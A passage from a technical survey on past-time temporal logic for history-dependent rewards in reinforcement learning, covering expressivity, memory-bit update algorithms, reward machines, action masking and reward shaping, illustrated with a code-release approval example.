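It is uncertain how often a designer will meet such patterns. Allchin extracted automata from the code of two real checking rules, one for divisibility by seven and one for the check digit in product barcodes. Both are permutation automata, and the barcode one has 20 states. Allchin also derived automata from seven public logs of processes such as procurement, loan applications and clinical care. Five of these have two states and stay in the accepting state once they reach it, while the other two depend only on the last few events. PLTL can define all seven. The sample is small and the automata only approximate the processes, but the results suggest that ordinary workflows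 need counting less often than checksums do.

### Weaker and stronger languages

PLTL is one level in a series of specification languages, each of which can define everything the previous one can and more.

| Language | Automata | Can define | Cannot define |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL[P] | a subclass of those without counters | a deployment with an approval at some earlier step | the release condition |
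| PLTL, LTLf | all automata without counters | the release condition | an even number of deployments |
| LDLf, reward machines, extended "$" logic | all finite automata | an even number of deployments | as many approvals as deployments |
| languages with an unlimited counter | no finite automaton is enough | as many approvals as deployments | depends on the language |

LTL[P], whose only temporal operator is P, can express that certain events occurred in a certain order, with gaps allowed between them, as in the earlier pattern f ∧ P(g₂ ∧ Pg₁). One idealised kind of transformer can recognise exactly the languages that LTL[P] defines.

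At the third level, De Giacomo and colleagues prove that PLDLf, a past version of LDLf, defines exactly the regular languages. In LDLf, the even-number pattern is

⟨((¬d)*; d; (¬d)*; d)*; (¬d)*⟩ end

which groups the deployments into pairs and leaves none over. These logics are as expressive as monadic second-order logic, which can make statements about sets of steps as well as single steps. That is enough to express parity. We can require a set of steps that contains the first deployment and then every other one, but not the last.

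Gretton proves that the "$" logic of Thiébaux and colleagues cannot count in cycles either. Gretton's extension replaces the single "$" with several numbered symbols. Each stands for its own set of traces, and the grammar has rules for combining these sets by union, intersection, complement, concatenation and star. The designer chooses which symbol carries the reward. The extended logic can define every regular language, and updating a formula after each step still takes time proportional to its length.

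None of these can define "as many approvals as deployments." After one approval, it takes one deployment to restore the balance, after two approvals it takes two, and so on. An automaton would need a different state for every possible number of outstanding deployments, but it has only finitely many states.

### Why the release condition needs S

LTL[P] cannot define the release condition, but the proof needs some care because papers differ on where they evaluate formulas. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, evaluate them one step after the end of the trace. They prove that LTL[P] then corresponds exactly to partially ordered automata, which never return to a state once they have left it. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, describe these as automata whose only loops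 go from a state to itself.

The release automaton fails this test because an approval leads from "not approved" to "approved" and a code change leads back. The automaton for "the last event was d" also fails, since its two states lead to each other. But when we evaluate formulas at the last step, as in the definition of PLTL above, the formula d defines that pattern without any temporal operator. The test therefore rejects a pattern that PLTL can define, so we need a different one.

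Wilke gives a test for the mirror-image logic, whose only operator looks forward. Reversed, the test applies to LTL[P] evaluated at the last step. A language is outside LTL[P] if and only if its minimal DFA has two states that are reachable from each other and some event leads from them to two different states. LTL[P] can define "the last event was d", because each event leads from both states of its DFA to the same state. It cannot define the release condition, because "not approved" and "approved" are reachable from each other, and a deployment leads from the first to "not approved" but from the second to "good deployment".

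Wilke's proof uses a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, who start at the last steps of two traces. In each round, Spoiler moves to an earlier step in either trace, and Duplicator must then move to an earlier step with the same event in the other trace or lose. Some formula with P nested at most k deep distinguishes the traces if and only if Spoiler can force a win within k rounds.

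For k = 2, take these two traces:

- a, c, a, c, a, d, which earns the reward
- a, c, a, c, d, which does not

Spoiler's best opening is to move to the last a in the first trace. Duplicator replies with the last a in the second. Up to these positions, the first trace is a, c, a, c, a and the second is a, c, a. The first is longer by one approval and one change, but both end in a. Whatever Spoiler does next, Duplicator can either keep this difference or make the two parts identical, so Duplicator survives both rounds. For larger k, we start both traces with k copies of a, c, and Duplicator survives k rounds in the same way. So no formula with P alone can separate all the rewarded traces from the others. Such a formula can express that approvals and changes alternated some fixed number of times, but not which of the two came last.

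Adding Y to P is still not enough to define the release condition, which needs S. Y and P can each express something the other cannot. A deployment directly after an approval, d ∧ Ya, needs Y, while "the first event was an approval" needs P. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that a language is outside LTL[P, Y] exactly when its minimal DFA has two different states that lead to each other and some word that leads from each of them back to itself. In the release automaton, these states are "not approved" and "good deployment". The word a, d leads from the first to the second, c leads back, and d leaves both unchanged. A long run of deployments can therefore put more steps between the present and the last approval or change than the formula's Y operators can cover. This result holds whether we evaluate formulas at the last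 step or just after it, because the choice makes no difference when both Y and P are available.

### What to do when no formula exists

If a pattern fails the test, a designer can limit how far the formula has to count. Let Cₖ mean "at least k deployments so far", so that C₂ is O(d ∧ Pd) and C₃ is O(d ∧ P(d ∧ Pd)). The following formula rewards the second, fourth and sixth deployments:

d ∧ ((C₂ ∧ ¬C₃) ∨ (C₄ ∧ ¬C₅) ∨ (C₆ ∧ ¬C₇))

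On the release trace, the formula is true at steps 2 and 6. The agent earns nothing for the eighth deployment or any later one, so the limit should be higher than the number of deployments in any realistic run.

Another option is to add a proposition that carries the missing information. Let r mean "the agent earned the reward at this step". A waiting period of two steps after each reward is then easy to write:

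d ∧ ¬(Yr ∨ YYr)

If the system deploys at every step, this formula gives rewards at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. The formula doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trace now contains extra information, which another part of the system has to supply. Recording past rewards is simple, but a proposition such as "the number of deployments is even" requires a component that counts deployments.

The designer can also switch to LDLf, PLDLf or a reward machine. A two-state reward machine can reward every second deployment and is easier to check than the long formula above. De Giacomo and colleagues show that translating PLDLf into an automaton has the same worst-case exponential bound as translating PLTL, so the extra expressive power need not make the automaton larger. But if the agent has to do the counting itself, a bounded pattern may be better, because networks often fail to learn permutation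 automata from reward alone.

Neither PLTL nor a reward machine can define a non-regular pattern such as equal numbers of approvals and deployments, but both can define a version that bounds the difference. For example, the designer can require the two numbers to be equal now and never to have differed by more than five. The automaton for this pattern needs 11 states for the differences from −5 to 5, and one more for traces that have gone outside this range. It has no counter, because a word that changes the difference changes it by the same amount each time, so repeating the word eventually takes the trace out of range for good. PLTL can therefore define this pattern, whose automaton has 12 states, although it cannot define the even-number pattern, whose automaton has two.

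## Turning a formula into memory that is updated at each step

An agent can tell whether d ∧ (¬c S a) is true by storing one bit instead of rereading its history, even after a million events. A program can work out from the formula which bit to store and how to update it. The same method works for every PLTL formula, because the value of a "since" formula at one step depends only on the current event and on values at the step before.

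### The identity for "since"

Recall that f S g is true at step i if g was true at some step k ≤ i and f has been true ever since. If k = i, then g is true now and f doesn't matter. If k < i, then f is true now, and f S g was already true at step i − 1 because of the same k. Conversely, either of these conditions makes f S g true now. Therefore

f S g ≡ g ∨ (f ∧ Y(f S g))

At step 0 the part with Y is false, so f S g has the same value as g.

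Let u stand for ¬c S a, the part of the release condition that needs memory. The identity gives

u = a ∨ (¬c ∧ previous u)

This is the on/off switch from the previous section, written as an update rule.

The other past operators have similar identities. Oφ is equivalent to φ ∨ YOφ. For "at every step so far", Bacchus and colleagues gave Hφ ≡ φ ∧ YHφ in 1997, but YHφ is always false at step 0, so this would make Hφ false there and at every later step, even if φ always holds. Writing φ ∧ ¬Y¬Hφ avoids the problem, as does setting the stored bit for Hφ to true before step 0.

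### The update algorithm

For each subformula of the form Yφ, the program stores the latest value of φ. For each subformula φ S ψ, it stores the latest value of φ S ψ itself. It then works as follows:

1. Before step 0, set every stored bit to false.
2. At each step, evaluate the subformulas from the shortest to the longest. The value of Yφ is the stored value of φ. The value of φ S ψ is ψ ∨ (φ ∧ the stored value of φ S ψ).
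3. Give the reward if the whole formula is true.
4. Replace the stored bits with the new values.

The repaired formula, d ∧ ¬c ∧ Y((¬c ∧ ¬d) S a), contains both a Y and an S, but one bit of memory is enough for both. Let w stand for (¬c ∧ ¬d) S a. Then w = a ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬d ∧ previous w), and the agent earns the reward if d ∧ ¬c ∧ previous w is true. The table shows both formulas on the release trace.

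| Step | Event | Previous u | u | Reward for d ∧ u | Previous w | w | Reward for d ∧ ¬c ∧ previous w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | off | on | 0 | off | on | 0 |
| 1 | d | on | on | **1** | on | off | **1** |
| 2 | d | on | on | **1** | off | off | 0 |
| 3 | c | on | off | 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 4 | d | off | off | 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 5 | a | off | on | 0 | off | on | 0 |
| 6 | d | on | on | **1** | on | off | **1** |

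The repaired formula's update rule differs from the other only in that a deployment turns w off, which prevents a second reward for the same approval.

The rule that rewards each version of the code only once, g ∧ ¬Y(¬c S g) with g = d ∧ u, needs two bits of memory. One is u, and the other is v = g ∨ (¬c ∧ previous v), which records whether the agent has already deployed the current version with approval. Only three of the four combinations of u and v can occur, because v is never on when u is off.

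Nested formulas need no extra machinery. Bacchus and colleagues use the example O(p S (q ∨ Yr)). Let z stand for p S (q ∨ Yr). The program stores r, z and Oz, and updates the last two by

- z = q ∨ previous r ∨ (p ∧ previous z)
- Oz = z ∨ previous Oz

A set of bits has to meet two requirements. Together with the current state, the bits must determine the reward, which Bacchus and colleagues call sufficiency. They must also determine their own next values, which is called dynamic closure. For the formula q ∧ YYp, one bit for YYp is enough to calculate the reward, but the program can't update it without a second bit for Yp. The algorithm meets both requirements because it stores a bit for every temporal subformula. If the stored bits are correct at one step, the identities make them correct at the next, so they are correct throughout the trace.

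However long the trace is, the memory takes at most one bit per temporal operator in the formula, and each update takes time proportional to the formula's length.

The same idea is also useful in planning, where a program must find actions that make a past formula true. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) adds such bits to the planning problem. The translated problem is only polynomially larger than the original, and ordinary planners such as Fast Downward can solve it without constructing an automaton.

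### An ordinary decision process with the same optimal value

With the bits added to its state, a decision process with history-dependent rewards becomes an ordinary MDP. Thiébaux and colleagues, adapting a definition from 1996 by Bacchus and colleagues, call an MDP equivalent to the original process if each of its expanded states is a copy of some original state and four conditions hold:

- The initial expanded state is a copy of the original initial state.
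- Each copy offers the same actions as the original state.
- Whenever an action can lead from s₁ to s₂ in the original process, every copy of s₁ leads to exactly one copy of s₂, with the same probability under each action.
- The reward in each expanded state equals the reward that the original process gives for the corresponding history.

The first three conditions ensure that every possible history of the original process matches exactly one sequence of expanded states. A history and its matching sequence have the same probability if the agent chooses the same actions, and the last condition gives them the same rewards. A policy that reads the expanded state therefore has the same value as the policy that works out the expanded state from the original history and chooses the same action.

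This also shows that the agent can forget the rest of the history without reducing the value it can achieve. Any history-dependent policy has a counterpart with the same value in the expanded process. That process is an ordinary MDP with discounted rewards, so some policy that depends only on the current expanded state is at least as good.

The memory bits satisfy the third condition because the current bits and the next state fully determine the new bits.

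For the release condition, suppose the agent can either deploy or request a review at each step. Its choice succeeds with probability 0.8, producing a deployment or an approval; otherwise, a developer changes the code. If the original state is the latest event, the expanded process has four states: an approval with u on, a code change with u off, a deployment with u on, and a deployment with u off. Only a deployment with u on earns a reward.

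Let x be the expected discounted reward still to come when u is on, and y the same quantity when u is off. The best policy deploys when u is on and requests a review when it is off. With β = 0.9, this gives

- x = 0.9 × (0.8 × (1 + x) + 0.2 × y)
- y = 0.9 × (0.8 × x + 0.2 × y)

The solution is x ≈ 5.90 and y ≈ 5.18. Requesting a review when u is on would lower x to 5.18, and deploying when u is off would lower y to 4.67, so neither change is worthwhile.

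The theorem guarantees that the bits are enough for an optimal policy, but a particular process may not require them. In this example, an agent can do just as well without them by requesting a review after each code change and deploying after any other event. If it starts after a code change, it never deploys unapproved code, so it can always tell from the latest event whether u is on. If another team could also deploy the code, the agent could no longer tell this from a deployment and would need the bit.

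### Regression and the three translations

There are several ways to build the expanded process, and they differ in how much unnecessary history they keep. The two that list every state explicitly use regression, which works out what must have been true at the previous step for a formula to be true now. Thiébaux and colleagues define the regression of a formula through the current state s as follows:

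- Reg(p, s) is "true" if p is true in s, and "false" otherwise.
- Reg(¬f, s) is ¬Reg(f, s), and Reg(f ∧ g, s) is Reg(f, s) ∧ Reg(g, s).
- Reg(Yf, s) is f.
- Reg(f S g, s) is Reg(g, s) ∨ (Reg(f, s) ∧ (f S g)).

The last rule comes from filling in the current state in the identity for "since". Regressing d ∧ u through a deployment gives u, because a deployment earns the reward only if the approval was already valid. Regressing it through an approval or a code change gives "false", because no deployment is happening.

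The 1996 paper by Bacchus and colleagues contains two translations based on regression. The simpler one, which Thiébaux and colleagues call PLTLSIM, labels each expanded state with every subformula that is true there. It starts from the initial state and uses regression to work out the labels of each successor. The result is correct but often much larger than necessary.

PLTLMIN first computes which subformulas matter in each state. It begins with the reward formula in every state, regresses it through each possible next state, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. For the release condition, the first round adds u. The second adds nothing, because regressing u gives "true" for an approval, "false" for a code change and u for a deployment. PLTLMIN then builds the expanded process using only these formulas. In the worst case, the memory and number of rounds needed for preprocessing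 grow exponentially with the formula's length.

The preprocessing can produce a smaller process when a reward becomes impossible. Thiébaux and colleagues use the formula q ∧ YYp in a process that can get stuck in a state where p is true and q is false. The reward is impossible there because q can never become true, but PLTLSIM continues to distinguish between histories. PLTLMIN stops distinguishing between them, so its process is smaller.

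The third translation, PLTLSTR, comes from the 1997 paper. It suits problems whose states are combinations of many variables. It adds the memory bits as further variables, each with a small decision tree that gives its next value, so the program never lists the expanded states. The translation takes little computation, but every state gets the same bits whether or not they matter there. In the release process, pairing each of the three events with the previous value of u gives six combinations, although four states are enough.

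PLTLSTR relies on the solution method to ignore irrelevant bits. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes every delivery too risky, the optimal policy will not attempt one, so the solver can ignore when the order was placed. PLTLMIN can't ignore it, because it keeps any history that could affect the reward under some policy, even a bad one.

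### What the 2006 experiments found

Bacchus and colleagues did not report implementing these translations. Thiébaux and colleagues implemented all three in one program, along with their own method, which is based on the "$" logic and builds only the states that the solver visits. Their main tests used four artificial domains and many randomly generated ones.

PLTLSIM was often ten times slower than PLTLMIN. Shrinking its result afterwards did not help much, because most of the time went into building the large process. PLTLSTR was nearly always the fastest method until it ran out of memory. The computer had only 500 megabytes, so a modern one would reach that point later, but the number of possible combinations still grows exponentially with the number of extra bits.

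The type of reward mattered more than the behaviour of the environment. The table gives results for three rewards on the artificial domains, with n between 1 and 12. The second column gives the size of the smallest equivalent process as a multiple of the original's size.

| Reward | Growth in the number of states | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first time that all n propositions are true | a constant factor | PLTLSTR with a check for reachable states | PLTLMIN |
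| n propositions true one after another from the start | proportional to n | "$" logic | PLTLSTR |
| all n propositions true exactly n steps ago | proportional to 2ⁿ | PLTLSTR | PLTLMIN |

The size of the smallest process therefore does not predict which method will be fastest. PLTLSTR came last on the second reward even though that reward needs little memory. Splitting a long sequence into separate subformulas loses the order of the events, which the program then has to reconstruct. The "$" method avoids this by handling the events one at a time.

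For rewards that require a response to a command, Thiébaux and colleagues recommend PLTLSTR if the response is hard to achieve, because PLTLSTR can then ignore the command. They recommend the "$" method if the command is unlikely, because that method starts tracking the response only after a command arrives.

The experiments also contradicted the claim that PLTLMIN always produces the smallest process. If two formulas earn the same reward, the agent doesn't need to know which was true, but PLTLMIN still distinguishes the two cases. In a test with n such formulas, the "$" method's process was at most three times the size of the original, while PLTLMIN's grew by a factor proportional to n.

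The same problem appeared in a more realistic example, in which an elevator earns a reward the first time it serves each passenger. PLTLMIN and PLTLSIM produced processes of the same size because both recorded which passengers the elevator had just served. PLTLSTR was fastest on small versions but soon ran out of memory, and the "$" method became the fastest as the problems grew. Each size was tested on a single random problem, so this ranking is less certain than the reason for the difference in size.

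### How large the memory can become

A formula with m stored bits has a DFA with at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ states, because each state is a combination of the bits' values and whether the formula is true at the latest step. The release condition has one stored bit, u, which gives four combinations. The formula can't be true when u is off, so three states remain, "not approved", "approved" and "good deployment".

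The number of bits is thus at most linear in the formula's length, and the size of the DFA is at most exponential. For future formulas on finite traces, the DFA can be doubly exponential. Camacho and colleagues gave a doubly exponential bound for PLTL as well, but the 2020 survey by De Giacomo and colleagues shows that a DFA of singly exponential size is enough.

The difference comes from the direction of reading. The future operator "until" satisfies the mirror-image identity f U g ≡ g ∨ (f ∧ X(f U g)), so a program could evaluate a future formula with one bit per temporal operator if it read the trace from end to beginning. But an agent sees events in the order they happen, so at each step it has to remember how the formula's truth would depend on the subformulas' values at the next step. With n such values there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each could make the formula true or false, so there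 are up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ different dependencies the agent might have to remember.

The survey's construction makes use of this asymmetry:

1. Replace every Y in the past formula with X and every S with U. The new formula has the same length and is true of exactly the reversed traces.
2. Translate it into an alternating automaton, whose size is linear in the formula. A transition in such an automaton can require, for example, that the rest of the trace be accepted from state q₂, or from both q₃ and q₄.
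3. Build a DFA for the reverse of the automaton's language. Each state of the DFA is a set of states of the alternating automaton, so the increase in size is only exponential.

The two reversals cancel out, so the DFA reads the original trace forwards. Since the alternating automaton's states correspond to subformulas, each set of states shows which subformulas are true, much as the memory bits do.

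*Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues) gives a future formula whose automaton reaches the doubly exponential size. An agent performs sequences of actions and, on receiving a command, must repeat some sequence of length n that it performed earlier. The formula's length grows with n², but the automaton's states have to record which sequences have occurred. With two actions and n = 5, there are 32 possible sequences and about 4.3 billion sets of them.

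Rewriting this rule as an equivalent past formula would not shrink its smallest DFA, which depends only on which traces are in the language. Since a past formula's DFA is at most exponential in the formula's length, the past formula would have to be exponentially long in n. The best known general translation first builds the doubly exponential DFA and then converts it into a past formula that can be exponentially larger than the DFA, so the overall blowup can be triply exponential.

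*Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) proves that each logic can express some patterns exponentially more briefly than the other. Any general translation, in either direction, must therefore make some formulas at least exponentially longer. No one has yet shown whether the increase must ever be triply exponential. A designer gains from PLTL only when the rule has a short past formula, as the release condition does.

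### The worst case for past formulas

Past formulas can also need exponentially many states. A program that evaluates Yᵏf has to store whether f was true at each of the last k steps, because each value will matter at some later step. This takes k bits, and all 2ᵏ combinations can occur. For example, d ∧ Yᵏa rewards a deployment exactly k steps after an approval. A reward machine for this formula needs 1,024 states if k = 10 and more than a million if k = 20, while a program that stores the bits separately needs only 10 or 20 bits.

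A deadline needs far fewer states than an exact delay. For "f at most k steps after a command q", only the time since the latest command matters, so k + 1 states are enough. However, for the formula f ∧ (Yq ∨ … ∨ Yᵏq), the update algorithm stores whether a command came at each of the last k steps, which again allows 2ᵏ combinations.

The designer can avoid this by writing the condition differently. Let z₁ = q, z₂ = q ∨ Yz₁, and so on up to zₖ = q ∨ Yzₖ₋₁. The formula f ∧ Yzₖ is equivalent and still needs k bits, but the i-th bit records whether a command came within the last i steps. If one bit is on, all the later ones are too, so only k + 1 combinations can occur. For k = 10, that is 11 combinations instead of 1,024.

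Thiébaux and colleagues found in their experiments that such differences in wording strongly affected running times. For example, Yⁿ(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) and Yⁿp₁ ∧ … ∧ Yⁿpₙ are equivalent, but the second has n times as many temporal subformulas, and the running times of all the PLTL methods differed between the two. The researchers advise designers to keep reward formulas as short as possible.

### Conversion to a reward machine

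*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a reward machine holds just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markovian again. To build one from a single PLTL formula, a program creates a state for each combination of memory bits that can occur, then runs the update from each state once for every possible event. The new bits determine the next state, and the formula's value determines the reward for that transition. The two release formulas produce the pair of two-state machines described earlier, which differ only in whether a rewarded deployment leaves the bit on.

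Camacho and colleagues translate each reward formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a method that also works for other specification languages. They run all the DFAs in parallel, so each state of the reward machine is a list containing one state from each DFA. The reward for a transition is the sum of the rewards for the formulas whose DFAs it moves into an accepting state. They prove that this machine gives the same rewards as the formulas. Its number of states is at most the product of the sizes of the DFAs.

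For the release condition, this method first produces a machine with three states. Two of them, "approved" and "good deployment", can be merged because each event leads to the same next state and earns the same reward from either one. Merging them gives the two-state machine. A Moore machine, which attaches rewards to states, must keep "approved" and "good deployment" separate because only one of them earns a reward.

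Minimisation matters more when there are several formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues consider n formulas, where the i-th gives a reward at step i if pᵢ is the only true proposition. If the separate DFAs run side by side, the number of states grows at least as fast as n!, while a single minimised reward machine needs only about n. Much of this saving comes from removing combinations of states that can never occur because all the DFAs count the same steps. The rest comes from not recording which formula produced a reward, a distinction PLTLMIN kept unnecessarily. Once the machine is built, standard learning algorithms can use its current state as part of their input.

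## Setting payments and training an agent that is given the memory

Even when the release system receives the bit u = ¬c S a as part of its input, what it learns depends on choices the formula does not specify, such as how much reward to give and whether to punish violations or make them impossible.

### How large the rewards should be

Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 for d ∧ u and adds a reward of −2 for an unapproved deployment, d ∧ ¬u. On the release trace, the deployment at step 4 then receives −2, or −1.31 after discounting, and the return falls from 2.24 to 0.93.

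Amounts that look sensible separately can combine badly. Take the release process from the previous section, in which the agent either deploys or requests a review, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose the company adds a bonus b for every deployment, approved or not. Rewards for different formulas add up, so an approved deployment now earns 1 + b and an unapproved one earns b. Let x and y again be the expected discounted reward still to come when u is on and off, for an agent that always requests a review when u is off. The equations for x and y give

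x − y = 0.72 × (1 + b)

When u is off, a successful review request moves the agent from y to x, while a successful deployment earns b and leaves it at y. Reviews are therefore worthwhile only if x − y ≥ b, which means b ≤ 0.72/0.28, or about 2.57. With a larger bonus, an agent that starts without approval never requests a review.

This limit is 0.8β/(1 − 0.8β), where β is the discount factor. It is 3.81 for β = 0.99 and 0.67 for β = 0.5, so an agent that discounts later rewards more heavily will skip reviews for a smaller bonus.

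*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) gives a general bound for a similar problem. The agent maximises R + λV, where R is the return from some other reward and V measures how well the agent satisfies a future-time formula. Let Rmax and Rmin be the largest and smallest values of the other reward at a single step, and suppose every policy that falls short of the highest possible V does so by more than ε. Then any weight λ above (Rmax − Rmin)/(ε(1 − β)) guarantees that the policy that maximises R + λV also maximises V. This is because two policies can differ in R by at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − β), so no gain in R can make up for a loss of λε. If the other reward ranges from 0 to 1, β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 100. Designers seldom know ε, so Shah and colleagues adjust λ by trial.

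Discounting also makes a reward worth less the longer it is delayed. Shah and colleagues avoid this with "eventual discounting", which discounts each reward by the number of rewards before it and ignores the time between them. On the release trace with β = 0.9, the total reward under the original formula would then be 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 instead of 2.24, and under the repaired one 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 instead of 1.43. This suits a designer who wants the agent to keep succeeding and does not mind when, but it does not reward a release system for deploying promptly.

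### Punishing violations or preventing them

An agent can still break a rule that carries a penalty, and during training it has to break the rule to learn how large the penalty is. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues) removes forbidden actions instead. The designer writes a PLTL formula for each action, and the agent may choose that action only if the formula is true of the history so far. For the release system, the formula for deploying is ¬c S a, which blocks only the deployment at step 4 of the release trace.

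Varricchione and colleagues prove that masking does not prevent the agent from finding the best policy that obeys the rules. As with rewards, adding the formulas' memory bits to the state gives an ordinary MDP, here without the forbidden actions. An optimal policy in this MDP earns as much as any rule-abiding policy that consults the whole history. The agent also obeys the rules from the first step of training.

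The guarantee assumes that the mask detects the propositions correctly and that every history leaves at least one action available. The designer may have to plan ahead to keep an action available. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to two litres per second. The mask allows the agent to open the valve only at 93 litres or less, because three seconds can add six litres and the level must stay below 100.

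An older method called shielding calculates such margins automatically from a future-time rule and a simplified model of the environment. The calculation can take time doubly exponential in the length of the rule. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask given the same information as a shield, including the state of the shield's model, can enforce anything the shield can. Masks are more convenient when the designer can easily say which action would break the rule, or has no model of the environment.

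The researchers tested masks in two small simulated environments. In Cocktail Party, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests. It must not serve alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or snack. An unmasked agent that earned extra rewards for following these rules committed a median of 164.5 violations per 4,000-episode training run. The masked agent could not commit any. It also learned to complete all four deliveries sooner, which the researchers attribute to its having fewer actions to choose from.

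In Boat Race, an agent should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. Each step costs 1, and reaching a checkpoint from the correct direction earns 3. The agent can therefore gain 1 every two steps by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. The unmasked agent learned to do this and scored 0 on a measure that subtracts anticlockwise moves from clockwise ones. The mask allows a move west only if

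¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east)

is true, meaning that the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one. This has the same form as the approval bit, and similar formulas cover the other directions. With this mask, the agent learned to sail complete laps.

A mask cannot replace the reward entirely. A release system that never deploys anything obeys its mask perfectly.

### Rewarding progress

An agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives. Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each visit to certain purple regions. An LTL formula also requires the agent to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one, but it receives the reward for this only after a full round. The trained agent collected the purple rewards and ignored the formula.

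Potential-based shaping provides earlier feedback without changing which policies are best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to each state. At every step the agent earns an additional βΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). For the release condition, we can set Φ to 1 when u is on and 0 when it is off. With β = 0.9, the rewards on the release trace become:

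| Step | Event | u before and after | Reward for d ∧ u | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | off, on | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | d | on, on | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | d | on, on | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | c | on, off | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | d | off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | a | off, on | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | d | on, on | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent now gets feedback as soon as it obtains an approval. It cannot gain extra reward by collecting approvals, as it could if the designer gave 0.9 for each one, because a second approval while u is on reduces its reward by 0.1 and losing the approval reduces it by 1.

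Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged because the potentials cancel. Each state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted, with the same discount, when the next step begins, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The first is 0 here, and the last adds 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the return is 2.72 instead of 2.24. In an endless run, this last term approaches 0. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) sets the final potential to 0 for runs that end. On the release trace, this changes the last shaping reward to −1 and brings the return back to 2.24.

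Camacho and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any event. They calculate the value of each machine state and use the negative of that value as the potential. In their coffee task, an agent that fetches the coffee and delivers it in the next step earns 1.8. An agent that waits forever at the start earns 0.09 per step, which adds up to 0.9 after discounting. Stepping on a decoration makes the task impossible to complete but still earns 0.9 immediately, so it is no better than waiting. Shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but did not help in a continuous environment where the agent used a neural network.

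Such potentials stay constant until the automaton changes state, so, as Cloete and colleagues point out, they give no guidance on how to reach the next event. Their method adds a rough measure of how close each proposition is to becoming true, such as the distance between a robot's gripper and an object. In their hardest environment, a simulated robot arm has to pick up cubes and bring them to given positions and orientations. The shaping raised success rates there from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%, depending on the formula. It made little difference in two simpler environments, where the agent could find the rewards without help.

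If the task is to hold a cube at a target position, combining these measures by rewarding the smaller of the two closeness values draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore have the designer mark propositions that tend to stay true once achieved, such as holding the cube, and their method guides the agent to achieve those first.

Another difficulty is that some of the automaton's routes to success may be physically impossible. In the example with coloured regions, one route requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at the same time. Shah and colleagues wait until the episode ends, find the route where the agent made the most progress, and reward it for that progress.

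### Monitoring rewards and degrees of truth

A designer can also reward partial success directly. De Giacomo and colleagues propose monitoring rewards, which assign four amounts to a formula instead of one, for when it is temporarily true, permanently true, temporarily false or permanently false. A formula is temporarily true if it is true now but some continuation of the trace would make it false, and permanently true if it is true now and no continuation would make it false. The two false cases are defined the same way, with true and false swapped.

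In Cliff Walking, for example, an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The formula is ¬cliff U goal. The agent gets −1 at each step while the formula is temporarily false, +1 when it becomes permanently true at the goal, and −100 when it becomes permanently false at the cliff. The automaton needs no extra states, because its current state determines which of the four cases applies. De Giacomo and colleagues reported no training results.

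The four cases are easy to confuse. In the paper's Taxi example, the agent should lose 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. The formula is "eventually a bad action", with a reward of −10 when it is "temporarily true". But this formula is temporarily false before the first bad action and permanently true afterwards, so the agent never loses the points. Moving the −10 to "permanently true" would take 10 points from the agent at every later step. The past formula "a bad action is happening now", with −10 whenever it is true, gives the intended penalty.

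The release condition can always become true or false again, so only two of the amounts apply to it. In contrast, H(d → u), "every deployment so far was approved", is temporarily true on the release trace up to step 3 and permanently false from step 4.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) lets propositions take any value between 0 and 1. In a pole-balancing task, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts. The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ, and the value of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the values of φ and ψ. "Eventually" takes the largest value so far and "always" the smallest. A program keeps these values in registers and updates them at each step. Safety rules can override all other rewards, so that after a violation the agent receives only zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run. If H(d → u) were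 such a rule in the release system, the agent would lose its reward at step 6, and its return would fall from 2.24 to 1.71.

Their monitors use future-time formulas, but the same rules turn the update for u into

u = max(a, min(1 − c, previous u))

If a is the share of required reviewers who have approved, two approvals out of four raise u from 0 to 0.5, so the agent earns half the reward for deploying code that only half the reviewers have approved. Unlike potential-based shaping, degrees of truth can therefore change which behaviour is best.

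Adalat and Belardinelli compared these quantitative monitors with ordinary true-or-false ones and with handcrafted rewards in 12 standard environments. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of each episode and averaged this over training, so the figures reflect both how quickly the agent learned and how well it eventually performed. The table shows results for six of the environments.

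| Environment | Handcrafted reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
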